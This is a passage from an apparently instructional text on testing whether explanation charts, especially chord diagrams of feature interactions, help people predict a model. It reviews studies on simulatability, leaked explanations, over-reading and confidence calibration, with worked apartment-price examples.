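Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions about the census model and a model that rated film reviews. LIME raised their accuracy on the census data by 11 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). Comparing each case to a similar known one raised their accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (1 to 18). The other explanations had no clear effect. Combining four explanations raised accuracy on the census data by only 0.3 points, so adding more information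 to a chart won't necessarily help.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations, but their participants also studied the same examples twice and predicted the same cases twice. Practice could have caused some of the improvement. A separate group that goes through both rounds without explanations would show how much practice contributes.

### When the explanation contains the answer

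An explanation leaks if people can read the model's output from it. LIME displays the predicted probability, and a waterfall plot ends at the prediction. People shown a case with its own plot can therefore give the model's prediction without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had tested people on the same cases the explanations described.

A chord diagram of a whole model doesn't show any individual prediction, so it can stay on the screen during the test. People then don't have to remember it, which matters because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples. A network drawn for a single case can reveal the prediction. If most of its lines have the colour for "pushes the output up", people can guess that the output is high.

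An experimenter can check for leaks by showing some people the explanation without the case and asking for the output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) does this with a language model, then splits the cases by whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. It calculates the gain from the explanation in each group and averages the two gains. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other 20 raise it by only 5. The ordinary average gain is 33 points, but the adjusted one is 22.5. Even explanations written by people often leak. About 85% do in one dataset and 97% in another.

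### Explanations of known correctness

An explanation may fail to help because it misdescribes the model or because people can't use it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how correct the explanations were.

Baer and colleagues showed 200 people line graphs and asked whether an AI would label each one Class A or Class B. The lines varied at random, but one stretch, covering 15% of the graph, contained an added peak (Class A) or valley (Class B). The random variation produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot. A coloured band, designed to look like the output of an attribution method, marked the part of the line that the AI supposedly used. The labels came from the peak-or-valley rule, not an actual AI, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation should highlight.

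In one group, the band marked the right stretch. In the other three, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that stretch. Even a correctly placed band didn't reveal the answer, because it marked the location but not whether the line had a peak or a valley there. With the band visible throughout, participants made 20 training predictions, seeing the AI's label after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback.

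| Correctness of the band | People | Mean test accuracy (chance = .50) | People who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

People were significantly less accurate at 70% correctness than at 85% or 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data fit anything from no loss to a loss of about 15 points. A non-inferiority test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, ruled out a further drop in accuracy of 10 points or more between 70% and 55% correctness. Accuracy at 70% was already close to chance, so it could not fall much further.

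People given fully correct explanations averaged .690, but their scores were split. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. The other 28 averaged at most 60%, and many were close to 50%. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. A designer testing a chord diagram should look for a similar split. If half the readers understand the chart and half don't, a short lesson for the second half may help more than a better colour scheme.

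Some people could predict the AI but not describe its rule. Of the 23 who predicted well when given fully correct explanations, 12 named peaks or valleys when asked what pattern the AI used, nine named something else, and two named no pattern. The other 11 may have been like the estate agent who can value apartments as the model does without knowing its rule, or they may have had trouble putting a shape into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured band, saying for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas". The equivalent for a chord diagram would be "the model uses the thick ribbons", which suggests that the person has seen the chart but learned nothing about the model.

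People's ratings were a poor guide to how well they predicted. When the explanations were fully correct, people who rated them more highly also tended to predict better, with correlations from .28 to .43. When the explanations were less correct, most of the correlations were close to zero. In the 55% group, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group predicted barely better than chance.

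When the explanation matched the model poorly, nobody predicted the model well, and when the match was perfect, more than half of the people still didn't. Predicting the model therefore depends both on how well the explanation matches it and on how well people can use the explanation.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether the 70% band just didn't help or drew people away from the right place. The AI was also always right, whereas a real model can be wrong about the world even when an explanation describes the model accurately. We don't know how people would have coped with that.

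These percentages don't transfer to chord diagrams. A band that is 70% correct is still close to the right place, but a chord diagram with 30% of its ribbon width on the wrong pairs could have its widest ribbon between two features the model ignores. The AI's rule also involved a single stretch of line rather than two features acting jointly, and the band gave new information about every case, while a chord diagram of a whole model is the same for every case. A designer could still use the method by taking a model with known interactions, moving a set share of the ribbon width to the wrong pairs, and finding the share at which people stop predicting well.

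### Language models as readers

Some researchers give the prediction task to a language model instead of people, which is faster and cheaper. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as readers in five experiments with 2,730 judgments in total. The model being explained forecasts a household's weekly electricity use, mainly from the previous seven weeks' use. The readers received SHAP values as numbers and, in some conditions, a text explanation that one of the two language models had written from those values.

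In the counterfactual test, Lukassen and colleagues changed the three features with the largest SHAP values for each of 60 weeks and asked the readers whether the forecast would be higher, lower or within 5% of the original. The readers were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% with the text as well, a difference that could be due to chance. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, but always answering "higher" would have scored 46.7%, because the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 weeks. The readers had the SHAP values in both conditions, so the test can't show whether those values helped.

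The task that Lukassen and colleagues call forward simulation tests whether readers can tell how accurate the model is, not whether they can predict its output. Readers saw the forecast and chose which of four ranges contained the difference between it and the household's actual use. They were right 35.8% of the time with only the forecast and the features, 41.7% when they also had SHAP values and the model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they had the text as well. Nearly half of the forecasts (29 of 60) had errors in the same range, so a reader who always chose that range would have beaten all three scores.

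A further experiment on the same task used a control worth copying, text about a different week, which serves the same purpose as a scrambled chart. The readers scored 45.0% without text, 47.9% with the right text, and 45.8% with the mismatched text. None of these differences was significant.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found much larger gains on another task. Three language models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to the second question, with and without an explanation of the answer to the first. When the explanation quoted the most influential sentence in the passage, the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Quoting the most influential word made almost no difference. The model's own step-by-step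 reasoning raised the share by 18 to 24 points.

About three-quarters of that last gain probably came from information about the passage that would help anyone answer the question. Reasoning written by Llama 3 raised matches by 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama 3, and by 18.2 points on average when it was predicting the other two models. In one example from Hong and Roth, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention the office in the second question, which nearly reveals the answer.

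A chord diagram could raise scores in the same way, by teaching people about apartments in general. To check for this, an experimenter can show some people the chart of a different model trained on the same data. If they predict the original model as well as people who saw its own chart, the benefit isn't specific to that chart.

Neither of these studies tested people. An earlier one, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), gave a similar task to 28 people and to language models. The people predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The language models improved more with explanations, by an average of about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and 31 for the weaker one.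 The comparison isn't exact, because the language models' averages cover more questions and more predicted models, and the language models could apparently decline to answer while people had to guess. Still, testing only language models would have made the explanations look very helpful.

People's predictions and the language model's also differed on individual questions. On the items that people answered, the language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

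Language models can also score well while largely ignoring the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a biography. Given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, the language models agreed with the classifiers more than 70% of the time on several datasets, even though the classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases. The language models were most likely solving the task themselves and making some of the same mistakes.

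Replacing the names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this but creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues made a fake explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for, and it beat every real explanation of the same type. Their readers were fairly small language models that didn't reason step by step. Stronger models might behave differently, though not necessarily more like people.

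### What would make a simulated reader count

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that matching some human results doesn't make language models interchangeable with people. They cite a comparison of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people showed none. A chart designer has to worry most about these false positives, because many explanations don't help people at all. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) adds that language models can differ substantially from one another, so a result may depend on which one the experimenter picks.

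Hullman and colleagues think statistical calibration is a sounder approach. The experimenter tests people on some of the items and uses their answers to correct the language model's results. Suppose a language model gets 75% of 1,000 items right. On a random 100 of these, it gets 74% right and people get 62%, which is 12 points lower. The corrected estimate for people on all 1,000 items is therefore 75 − 12 = 63%.

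The experimenter has to make this correction separately for each chart. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped language models much more than people, so a correction calculated without explanations would have been wrong when explanations were shown. The method also saves little when the language model's answers are only loosely related to people's, as they were in that experiment.

The readers in these experiments worked from text and numbers, so they never had to judge the width of a ribbon or follow it across a crowded circle. Before using a language model to choose between chord diagrams, an experimenter would need to give it the pictures and show that it makes the same kinds of mistakes as people and ranks new charts in the same order as they do. Until then, language models are better suited to finding faulty questions. If a capable model can't answer a question from the numbers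 behind a chart, people looking at the ribbons probably can't either.

### Writing prediction items for a pair

A prediction item for a chart of pairs should test whether people understand the interaction, not just the separate effects of the two features. The apartment model that adds €40,000 only for being both large and near a park can supply such items. An experimenter tells people that a large apartment near a park is priced at €240,000 and asks what the model would predict in three situations:

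- The park disappears. (€200,000.)
- The apartment becomes small. (€200,000.)
- Both happen. (€200,000.)

People who think each feature contributes separately will add the two €40,000 losses and answer €160,000 to the last question. In the model that adds €30,000 for size and €30,000 for a park, the three answers are €210,000, €210,000 and €180,000, and adding the losses is correct. The test needs both pairs whose losses add and pairs whose losses don't, or people can do well just by never adding.

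An experimenter can also tell people the results of the two single changes and ask only what happens when both features change. To answer, people still need the joint effect (€40,000 in the first model, zero in the second), which the ribbon is supposed to show. If people with the chart do better on this question than people without it, they have probably learned something from the ribbons.

Ribbon width alone often doesn't settle the answer. The three models in this table have different rules, with prices in thousands of euros.

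| Rule | Small, no park | Large, no park | Small, park | Large, park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for large apartments near a park | 200 | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| Penalty for large apartments near a park | 240 | 240 | 240 | 200 |
| Bonus for small apartments near a park | 200 | 200 | 240 | 200 |

The joint effect is €40,000 in size in all three models, so a chart without signs shows identical ribbons for them. But taking the park away from a large apartment lowers the price by €40,000 under the large-apartment bonus, raises it by €40,000 under the penalty, and leaves it unchanged under the small-apartment bonus. Readers can't tell from the ribbon which of these will happen.

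Colouring the ribbon by the sign of the joint effect for a large apartment near a park would set the large-apartment bonus apart from the other two rules but, as in Oh's example, would not separate those two from each other. For that, people also need to know the park's average effect. If half of all apartments are large, then

effect of a park on a large apartment = average effect of a park + ½ × joint effect

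Under the penalty, a park lowers prices by €20,000 on average, so its effect on the price of a large apartment is −20 − 20 = −40 thousand euros. Under the small-apartment bonus, a park raises prices by €20,000 on average, so the effect is 20 − 20 = 0. A designer who wants readers to predict prices therefore has to print signed joint effects in euros and show each feature's average effect next to the ring, perhaps as a bar chart.

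An unsigned ribbon between park and apartment size shows that a park changes the price by a different amount for large apartments than for small ones, and a wider ribbon means a bigger difference. If no ribbon joins the two features, the amounts are the same, unless the designer has hidden small interactions. A test of an ordinary chord diagram can fairly ask about these differences, and people can answer without knowing any prices.

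The mix of items also affects the scores. In Hong and Roth's experiment with people, accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the researchers altered the questions. An experimenter should therefore choose the kinds of changes before the test and use the same items for every chart. The predicted price should rise, fall and stay the same equally often, and some models should work in unexpected ways, for example by predicting lower prices near parks. Each item should also state the values of the other features. If a cat ban cancels the park bonus, a ribbon that averages over all apartments may mislead people about an apartment that bans cats.

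In one of Hase and Bansal's items, the model had rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and one explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the condition no longer applied and the explanation gave no basis for predicting the new rating. With explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

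*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls an altered case "unsimulatable" if the explanation doesn't imply any output for it, and excludes such cases when calculating how often people's predictions match the model. For a chord diagram, an experimenter can identify these cases by finding two models that would produce the same chart but give different answers, as with the three pricing rules. The correct response to such a case is "You cannot tell from this chart", even if a lucky guess would match the model.

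## Measuring over-reading and misplaced confidence

Few people answer "You cannot tell from this chart", even when they should. In the housing study, 91% of people predicted a rise or fall in price that SHAP values can't reveal. They were over-reading, or drawing a conclusion about the model that the chart doesn't support. An ordinary reading quiz can't detect over-reading, because the answer to every question is on the chart.

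Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without formal training in machine learning to see how over-reading happens. They looked at three explanations of a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit: a bar chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation (the smallest change to the application that would produce a better score), and a set of ICE curves (another name for the ceteris-paribus plots in the loan study).

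The interviewees generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't show enough to answer a question, they rarely noticed. They assumed a rule about how the explanation worked and used it to answer. All nine judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its curve. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important. Four used SHAP values to decide how a feature ought to change, including one who said of three features with negative values that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

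These rules sound reasonable, and nothing on the chart shows why they fail. A steep curve means the score would change quickly if the feature changed. But if the applicant's value for that feature is average, the feature may contribute nothing to the current score, as in a linear model.

A clear chart can therefore mislead people more easily than a confusing one. Someone who finds the widest ribbon straight away can misjudge what it means for prices without the warning they would have had from getting lost among crossing ribbons.

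People also read causes into charts. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) reviews experiments in which people mistook correlation for causation in bar charts, line graphs and scatter plots. The size of the error varied between chart types, and *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019) reports three experiments on how design affects it. In the experiments in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024), people inferred causes from the names of two variables alone, and this belief then affected how they judged the chart. The ribbons in a chord diagram may work differently from bars and lines, but most people already have opinions about how parks and apartment prices are related, and those opinions could affect how they read the ribbons.

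The questions a chord diagram can't answer depend on how the designer calculated it. For example, the ribbons for the four apartment features might show unsigned interaction strengths, averaged over all the apartments in the data.

| Conclusion | Does the chart support it? |
|---|---|
| Area and park interact more strongly than park and cats. | Yes |
| Storey and park do not interact. | Yes, unless the designer hid weak pairs |
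| A park raises the predicted price of a large apartment. | No, the ribbons have no sign |
| Area matters more to the model than storey. | No, segments leave out each feature's own effect |
| Area and park are the strongest pair for this apartment. | No, the ribbons are averages |
| The same pattern holds for a 500 m² apartment. | No, if the data contain no apartments of that size |
| Opening a park nearby would raise what buyers pay. | No, the chart describes a model, not buyers |

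The conclusions marked "No" can be turned into test items. Some of them are probably true, and people may believe them for good reasons unrelated to the chart. The question should therefore be "Does the chart show that area matters more to the model than storey?" rather than "Does area matter more?" It also helps to ask a separate group the second question without the chart, to estimate how many people already believed that area matters more.

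### Answerable and open statements

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues measured over-reading in an online experiment with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. The model used up to seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index, to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a disease. It was a logistic regression for 101 people and a decision tree for the other 99. Both are simple enough for the explanations to match the model exactly, so inaccurate explanations can't account for people's mistakes.

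Everyone saw four explanations in random order:

- *Feature importance* was a bar chart ranking the features by their importance to the whole model.
- *The decision surface* was a map of one person's predicted result as two features varied and the others stayed fixed.
- *The counterfactual* was a sentence, for example that with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29 the person would have had a low risk.
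- *The model architecture* was the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation with a table of coefficients.

Each explanation came with a different disease and patient so that people couldn't carry over what they had learned from another explanation. For each explanation, people marked two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement could be judged from the explanation, and the correct answer to the other was "cannot infer". For the decision surface, a statement that could be judged was that raising the patient's glucose to 135, with everything else unchanged, would change the result from low to high risk. The statement that couldn't be judged was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors in the patient's result. People also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

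| Explanation | Right on the answerable statement | Right on the open statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the coefficients of a logistic regression that Xuan and colleagues fitted to the answers. The 39% score for counterfactuals corresponds to log-odds of −0.45. The coefficient for feature importance is 0.92 lower, so its log-odds are −1.37, which gives 1 / (1 + e^1.37) ≈ 20%. Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%, so people did worse than chance on the open statements about feature importance and the decision surface.

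Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. The comparison between the decision surface and the counterfactual supports this well, because their open statements were identically worded in the decision-tree version. The model architecture fits less well, because it was the hardest to understand, yet people did not do significantly better on its open statement than on those for the two easiest explanations. The pattern also doesn't hold from person to person, since people who did well on the answerable statements were not significantly better or worse on the open ones. A designer therefore can't predict over-reading from a reading score and has to measure it separately.

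People's ratings of how easy a chart is to understand can be misleading. They rated the decision surface and feature importance easiest, but scored lowest on the open statements about these two. People with a technical background did better than others on the answerable statements, but not significantly better on the open ones.

The "cannot infer" option is an imperfect measure because people may choose it when they are confused. On average, people chose it 1.875 times in eight answers. The open scores in the table account for about 1.1 of those, which leaves nearly 0.8 for the four answerable statements. People therefore chose "cannot infer" on about 28% of open statements, where it was right, and about 19% of answerable ones, where it was wrong, a difference of only nine percentage points. Some of the counterfactual's better score may come from people who hadn't understood the sentence.

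Subtracting the second rate from the first corrects for this. Someone who answers "cannot infer" to everything gets every open item right, but the difference between their two rates is zero. A test can also offer "I don't know" as a separate option, so that people can distinguish between what the chart doesn't show and what they don't understand.

Average confidence fell only from 72 on the answerable statements to 67 on the open ones, while accuracy fell by more than half. On answerable statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, for all four explanations. On open statements, people who were wrong were more confident, and the difference was significant for feature importance and the model architecture. Xuan and colleagues describe people as well calibrated on answerable statements and overconfident on open ones.

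Part of the reversal may come from the answer options. The right answer to an open statement was always "cannot infer", which people also tend to pick, with low confidence, when they are unsure. Comparing confidence in these answers with confidence in "cannot infer" answers to answerable statements would show how much of the reversal this explains. "Well calibrated" is also a loose description, because people can be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones without being right 70% of the time when they say 70%.

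### Four measures of confidence

To measure calibration, the experimenter asks after each item how likely it is that the answer is right, from 0 to 100%. People need to hear what the numbers mean, for instance that about seven in ten of the answers they give at 70% should be right. The experimenter can then calculate four things:

- The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence.
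- The calibration curve groups answers by confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. With perfect calibration, the points lie on the diagonal.
- The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², with confidence written as a fraction and the outcome as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores .25.
- The difference in confidence is mean confidence on right answers minus mean confidence on wrong answers. It shows whether people can tell which of their answers to trust.

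Suppose a test of a chord diagram has 8 answerable items and 4 open ones. On the answerable items, people are 80% confident in each answer and get 6 of 8 right. On the open items, they are 75% confident in each answer and get 1 of 4 right.

On the answerable items, the squared error is (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 for each right answer and 0.80² = 0.64 for each wrong one, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 8 = 0.19. On the open items, the squared error is 0.0625 for each right answer and 0.5625 for each wrong one, so the score is (1 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.5625) / 4 ≈ 0.44.

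| | 8 answerable items | 4 open items | All 12 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 25% | 58% |
| Confidence gap | 5 points | 50 points | 20 points |
| Brier score | .19 | .44 | .27 |
| Difference in confidence | 0 | 0 | 2 points |

The pooled gap of 20 points describes neither set, and it depends on how many open items the designer included. With 11 answerable items and one open item, the same people would have a pooled gap of about 9 points, and the chart would look harmless. The pooled difference in confidence is also misleading. Within each set, people are equally confident in every answer. They appear two points more confident when they are right only because the set with more right answers also has slightly higher confidence.

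When confidence is constant, the Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier score = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + gap²

The first part is 0.1875 for both the answerable items (0.75 × 0.25) and the open ones (0.25 × 0.75), so the whole difference between .19 and .44 comes from the gap. People would have scored better on the open items by saying 50% every time, and better still by saying 25%.

A gap of zero between mean confidence and accuracy doesn't prove good calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Say someone is 90% sure of ten answers and gets five right, then 50% sure of another ten and gets nine right. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%. The calibration curve shows both errors, since they got 50% right where they said 90% and 90% right where they said 50%. Their Brier score is .33, and they are on average 19 points more confident when they are wrong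 than when they are right.

The curve needs many answers. If 100 people answer four open items each and the experimenter sorts the 400 answers into five equal groups, the share of correct answers in each group is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. For smaller tests, the gap and the Brier score are more practical.

The figures from Xuan and colleagues resemble the worked example. Accuracy averaged 64% on answerable statements and about 28% on open ones, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are about 8 and 39 points. Pooling all the statements would give a gap of 24 points. These gaps are rough, because people rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and may not have meant it as a probability, but the scale alone can't explain a difference of about 30 points between the two gaps. A comparison between charts should report both gaps for each chart, because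 the graphical form of an explanation can change people's confidence without changing their understanding.

### Rating understanding before and after using it

Confidence in a single answer differs from the feeling of understanding a whole model. Psychologists call an inflated sense of understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil measured this illusion for everyday objects by asking people to rate their understanding before and after giving an explanation. Chromik (2021), in *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, reports two experiments that apply this method to SHAP values. One had 40 participants on video calls with a moderator, and the other had 107 working alone online.

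The model was a random forest that used seven features to predict whether a borrower would default. People saw a table of 16 loan applications, with each cell shaded red if that value raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. They could load a different 16, or make up an application and see the model's prediction. The display is closer to a heat map than to a chord diagram, but the task was similar, since people had to work out the model's general behaviour from coloured attribution values.

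People rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A rating of 1 meant being able to name the features, 4 meant knowing their relative importance, and 7 meant knowing how much individual values mattered and how features interacted.

| Mean rating after | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
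| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the right answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People with a moderator answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and people online averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered the rating they had given after exploring.

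Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the group with a moderator. That group spent about ten minutes exploring the SHAP values, while the online group spent less than four. The online group also made larger errors and was more confident in its predictions. Asking people to write an explanation may therefore not make them more realistic in a quick online survey.

Taking the test barely changed the ratings either, even though people got about five of the eight questions wrong. After they saw the answers, the online group's average fell below the 4.33 they had given before seeing any SHAP values. Their understanding presumably hadn't declined, so the early rating was probably too high as well.

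A change in people's standards can cause part of a fall like this. In the interviews in *Better Together?* (2024), most participants gave the same rating before and after seeing explanations, yet said their understanding had improved. They said they had changed their idea of "good understanding" once they saw how much there was to know. The reference points on Chromik's scale make such shifts less likely but don't rule them out.

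Asking people to forecast their score avoids the problem because the standard can't shift. After people have explored the chart, the experimenter asks how many of the eight questions they expect to get right. If they say six on average and get three, they have overestimated themselves by three questions. The forecast has to come before the test. In the study in *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains the inner workings of language models to non-experts, people rate their understanding of each topic only after a 13-item knowledge test. Ratings made after the test are better informed, but they can't show how much people overestimated themselves beforehand.

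### Remedies that people have tried

The simplest remedy for over-reading is to offer "cannot be told" as an answer. This option is essential for measuring over-reading, but there is little sign that it prevents over-reading. Nearly everyone in the housing study ignored it. The 200 people in the disease study could choose it for every statement, but did so less than a quarter of the time. None of these experiments compared people with and without the option, so it may still reduce over-reading somewhat.

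Another remedy is to state what the chart omits. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that this is enough, because a full list of what any explanation omits would overwhelm readers and still wouldn't supply the missing information. They propose adding a complementary explanation, chosen to answer the question readers are most likely to get wrong. For example, someone who sees a counterfactual would also see the SHAP values for the same case, so they don't have to guess which features were important.

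They express the benefit of adding explanation Y to explanation X as

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

Here H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. The overlap should be small but not zero, since people need something in common to connect the two. The formula is mainly conceptual, because the paper gives rough indicators, such as the number of features, but no procedure for calculating these amounts from a real chart. The formula rules out pairing a chord diagram with a heat map of the same interaction table, which would add almost no information. A bar chart of each feature's average effect on the price covers the same features and adds information that the chord diagram doesn't show.

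The 2025 paper left testing on people to later work, and the 2026 study that began with the nine interviews did some of it. Its interviews suggest that a second chart isn't enough by itself. When interviewees saw all three explanations side by side, they tended to rely on a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One interviewee ranked the features from the ICE curves, saw that the SHAP values seemed to agree, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance.

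Xuan and colleagues then tested two remedies on 316 people. Each person studied either SHAP bars or ICE curves for two credit applicants. A baseline group saw only the explanation and a short note about its purpose. A second group also asked a chatbot at least five questions about each applicant, and the chatbot pointed out when the explanation couldn't provide an answer and why. For a third group, the chatbot did the same and then showed another explanation that could. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation left six of the ten open, and every question included the option "cannot tell from this explanation".

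| Share right | Baseline | Limits stated | Limits stated and another explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP bars, open questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, open questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP bars, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Scores on answerable questions also rose, so people hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. For ICE curves, the group with both remedies scored 13.4 points higher on these questions than the baseline group.

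The comparison with the baseline probably overstates the chatbot's benefit. The chatbot groups took about 16 minutes and the baseline group took 10, and the chatbot's knowledge base included the recurring mistakes from the interviews, which the test also covered. The two chatbot groups spent about the same time, so comparing them is fairer. Between those groups, adding another explanation raised scores on open questions by 16 points for SHAP bars and 26 for ICE curves. No group in the experiment saw another explanation without a statement of limits, so the evidence that another explanation alone fails comes only from the nine interviews.

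People who learned what SHAP bars leave out rated them as less detailed than the baseline group did, although both groups saw the same bars. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore remove a warning about these limits that was working. People also wanted to know more than the explanation on the screen told them, and 77.5% of the questions they typed went beyond it.

A different approach starts from the reader's conclusion. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which people type what they think a chart shows. A language model turns the text into a precise claim and prompts the reader for any missing details. The program then highlights the relevant parts of the chart and also draws another kind of chart if that would suit the claim better. In one example,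 a reader concludes from a scatter plot of SHAP values that blood pressure contributes to worse diabetes in most patients. The program restates this as a claim that more patients have positive SHAP values for blood pressure than negative ones, and draws a plot that shows the opposite is true.

Twenty-five people tried the prototype online. When they hadn't noticed from the original chart that a statement was wrong, they spotted the error 56% of the time after seeing the new chart. Nuthalapati and colleagues call the test preliminary and describe no control group, so some people might have found the error just by looking at the original chart again.

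The method also seems better suited to misreadings than to over-reading. It recognises three kinds of claim, all about attribution values, which can be checked against the data behind the chart. The reader's sentence about blood pressure could equally have been a claim about what makes diabetes worse, which no chart of SHAP values can confirm. Restating it as a count of positive and negative values removes the over-reading without pointing it out. If the count had supported the sentence, the reader could have left more convinced of a causal claim. A version for chord diagrams would need a fourth outcome, in which the program tells the reader that the chart can't show whether the claim is true.

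For a printed chord diagram, the best-supported remedy is a specific statement of what readers are likely to get wrong, followed by the information they were looking for. Under the apartment chart, it might read: "A wide ribbon does not mean that the pair raises the price. The bars on the right show whether each feature raises or lowers it on average." The evidence comes from a chatbot that responded to each person's own questions, so a fixed caption could well help less. The 316 people also never rated their confidence. Those given both remedies still got more than a third of the open questions wrong, and they may have been as sure of those answers as the people without any help.

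## Designing and analysing a full comparison

People who see a chord diagram can do well on a test for reasons that have nothing to do with its ribbons. They may learn the model from examples, guess well, or try harder because someone has given them a chart. To separate these causes, a study needs several comparison groups. The one set out here has five, which all see the same example predictions and answer the same questions about the same model:

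- The no-chart group sees only the examples.
- The list group also sees the interacting pairs as text, ranked by strength.
- The heat map group sees the same pairs as shaded cells in a grid.
- The chord group sees them as ribbons.
- The scrambled group sees the same ring and ribbons, but with the feature names shuffled around the ring.

The list, the heat map and both chord diagrams print the strength of each pair as a number. If only the list had numbers, it would differ from the charts in precision as well as layout.

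| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Chord diagram and no chart | The chart changes people's answers, for whatever reason |
| Chord diagram and scrambled chart | It matters whether the ribbons are right |
| Scrambled chart and no chart | Having a chart changes people's answers or confidence even when it is wrong |
| Chord diagram and heat map | Ribbons work better or worse than cells |
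| Chord diagram and list | A picture works better or worse than text |

The study has to test each of these comparisons directly. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people saw feature importance scores, one of two kinds of counterfactual explanation, or no explanation. Only counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation. This doesn't show that they worked better than the importance scores, because one explanation's effect can be just large enough to be significant while another's is just too small.

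### Why one group gets a wrong chart

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) starts from a well-known experiment at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages, 60% of people agreed. That rose to 94% when the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", but also to 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

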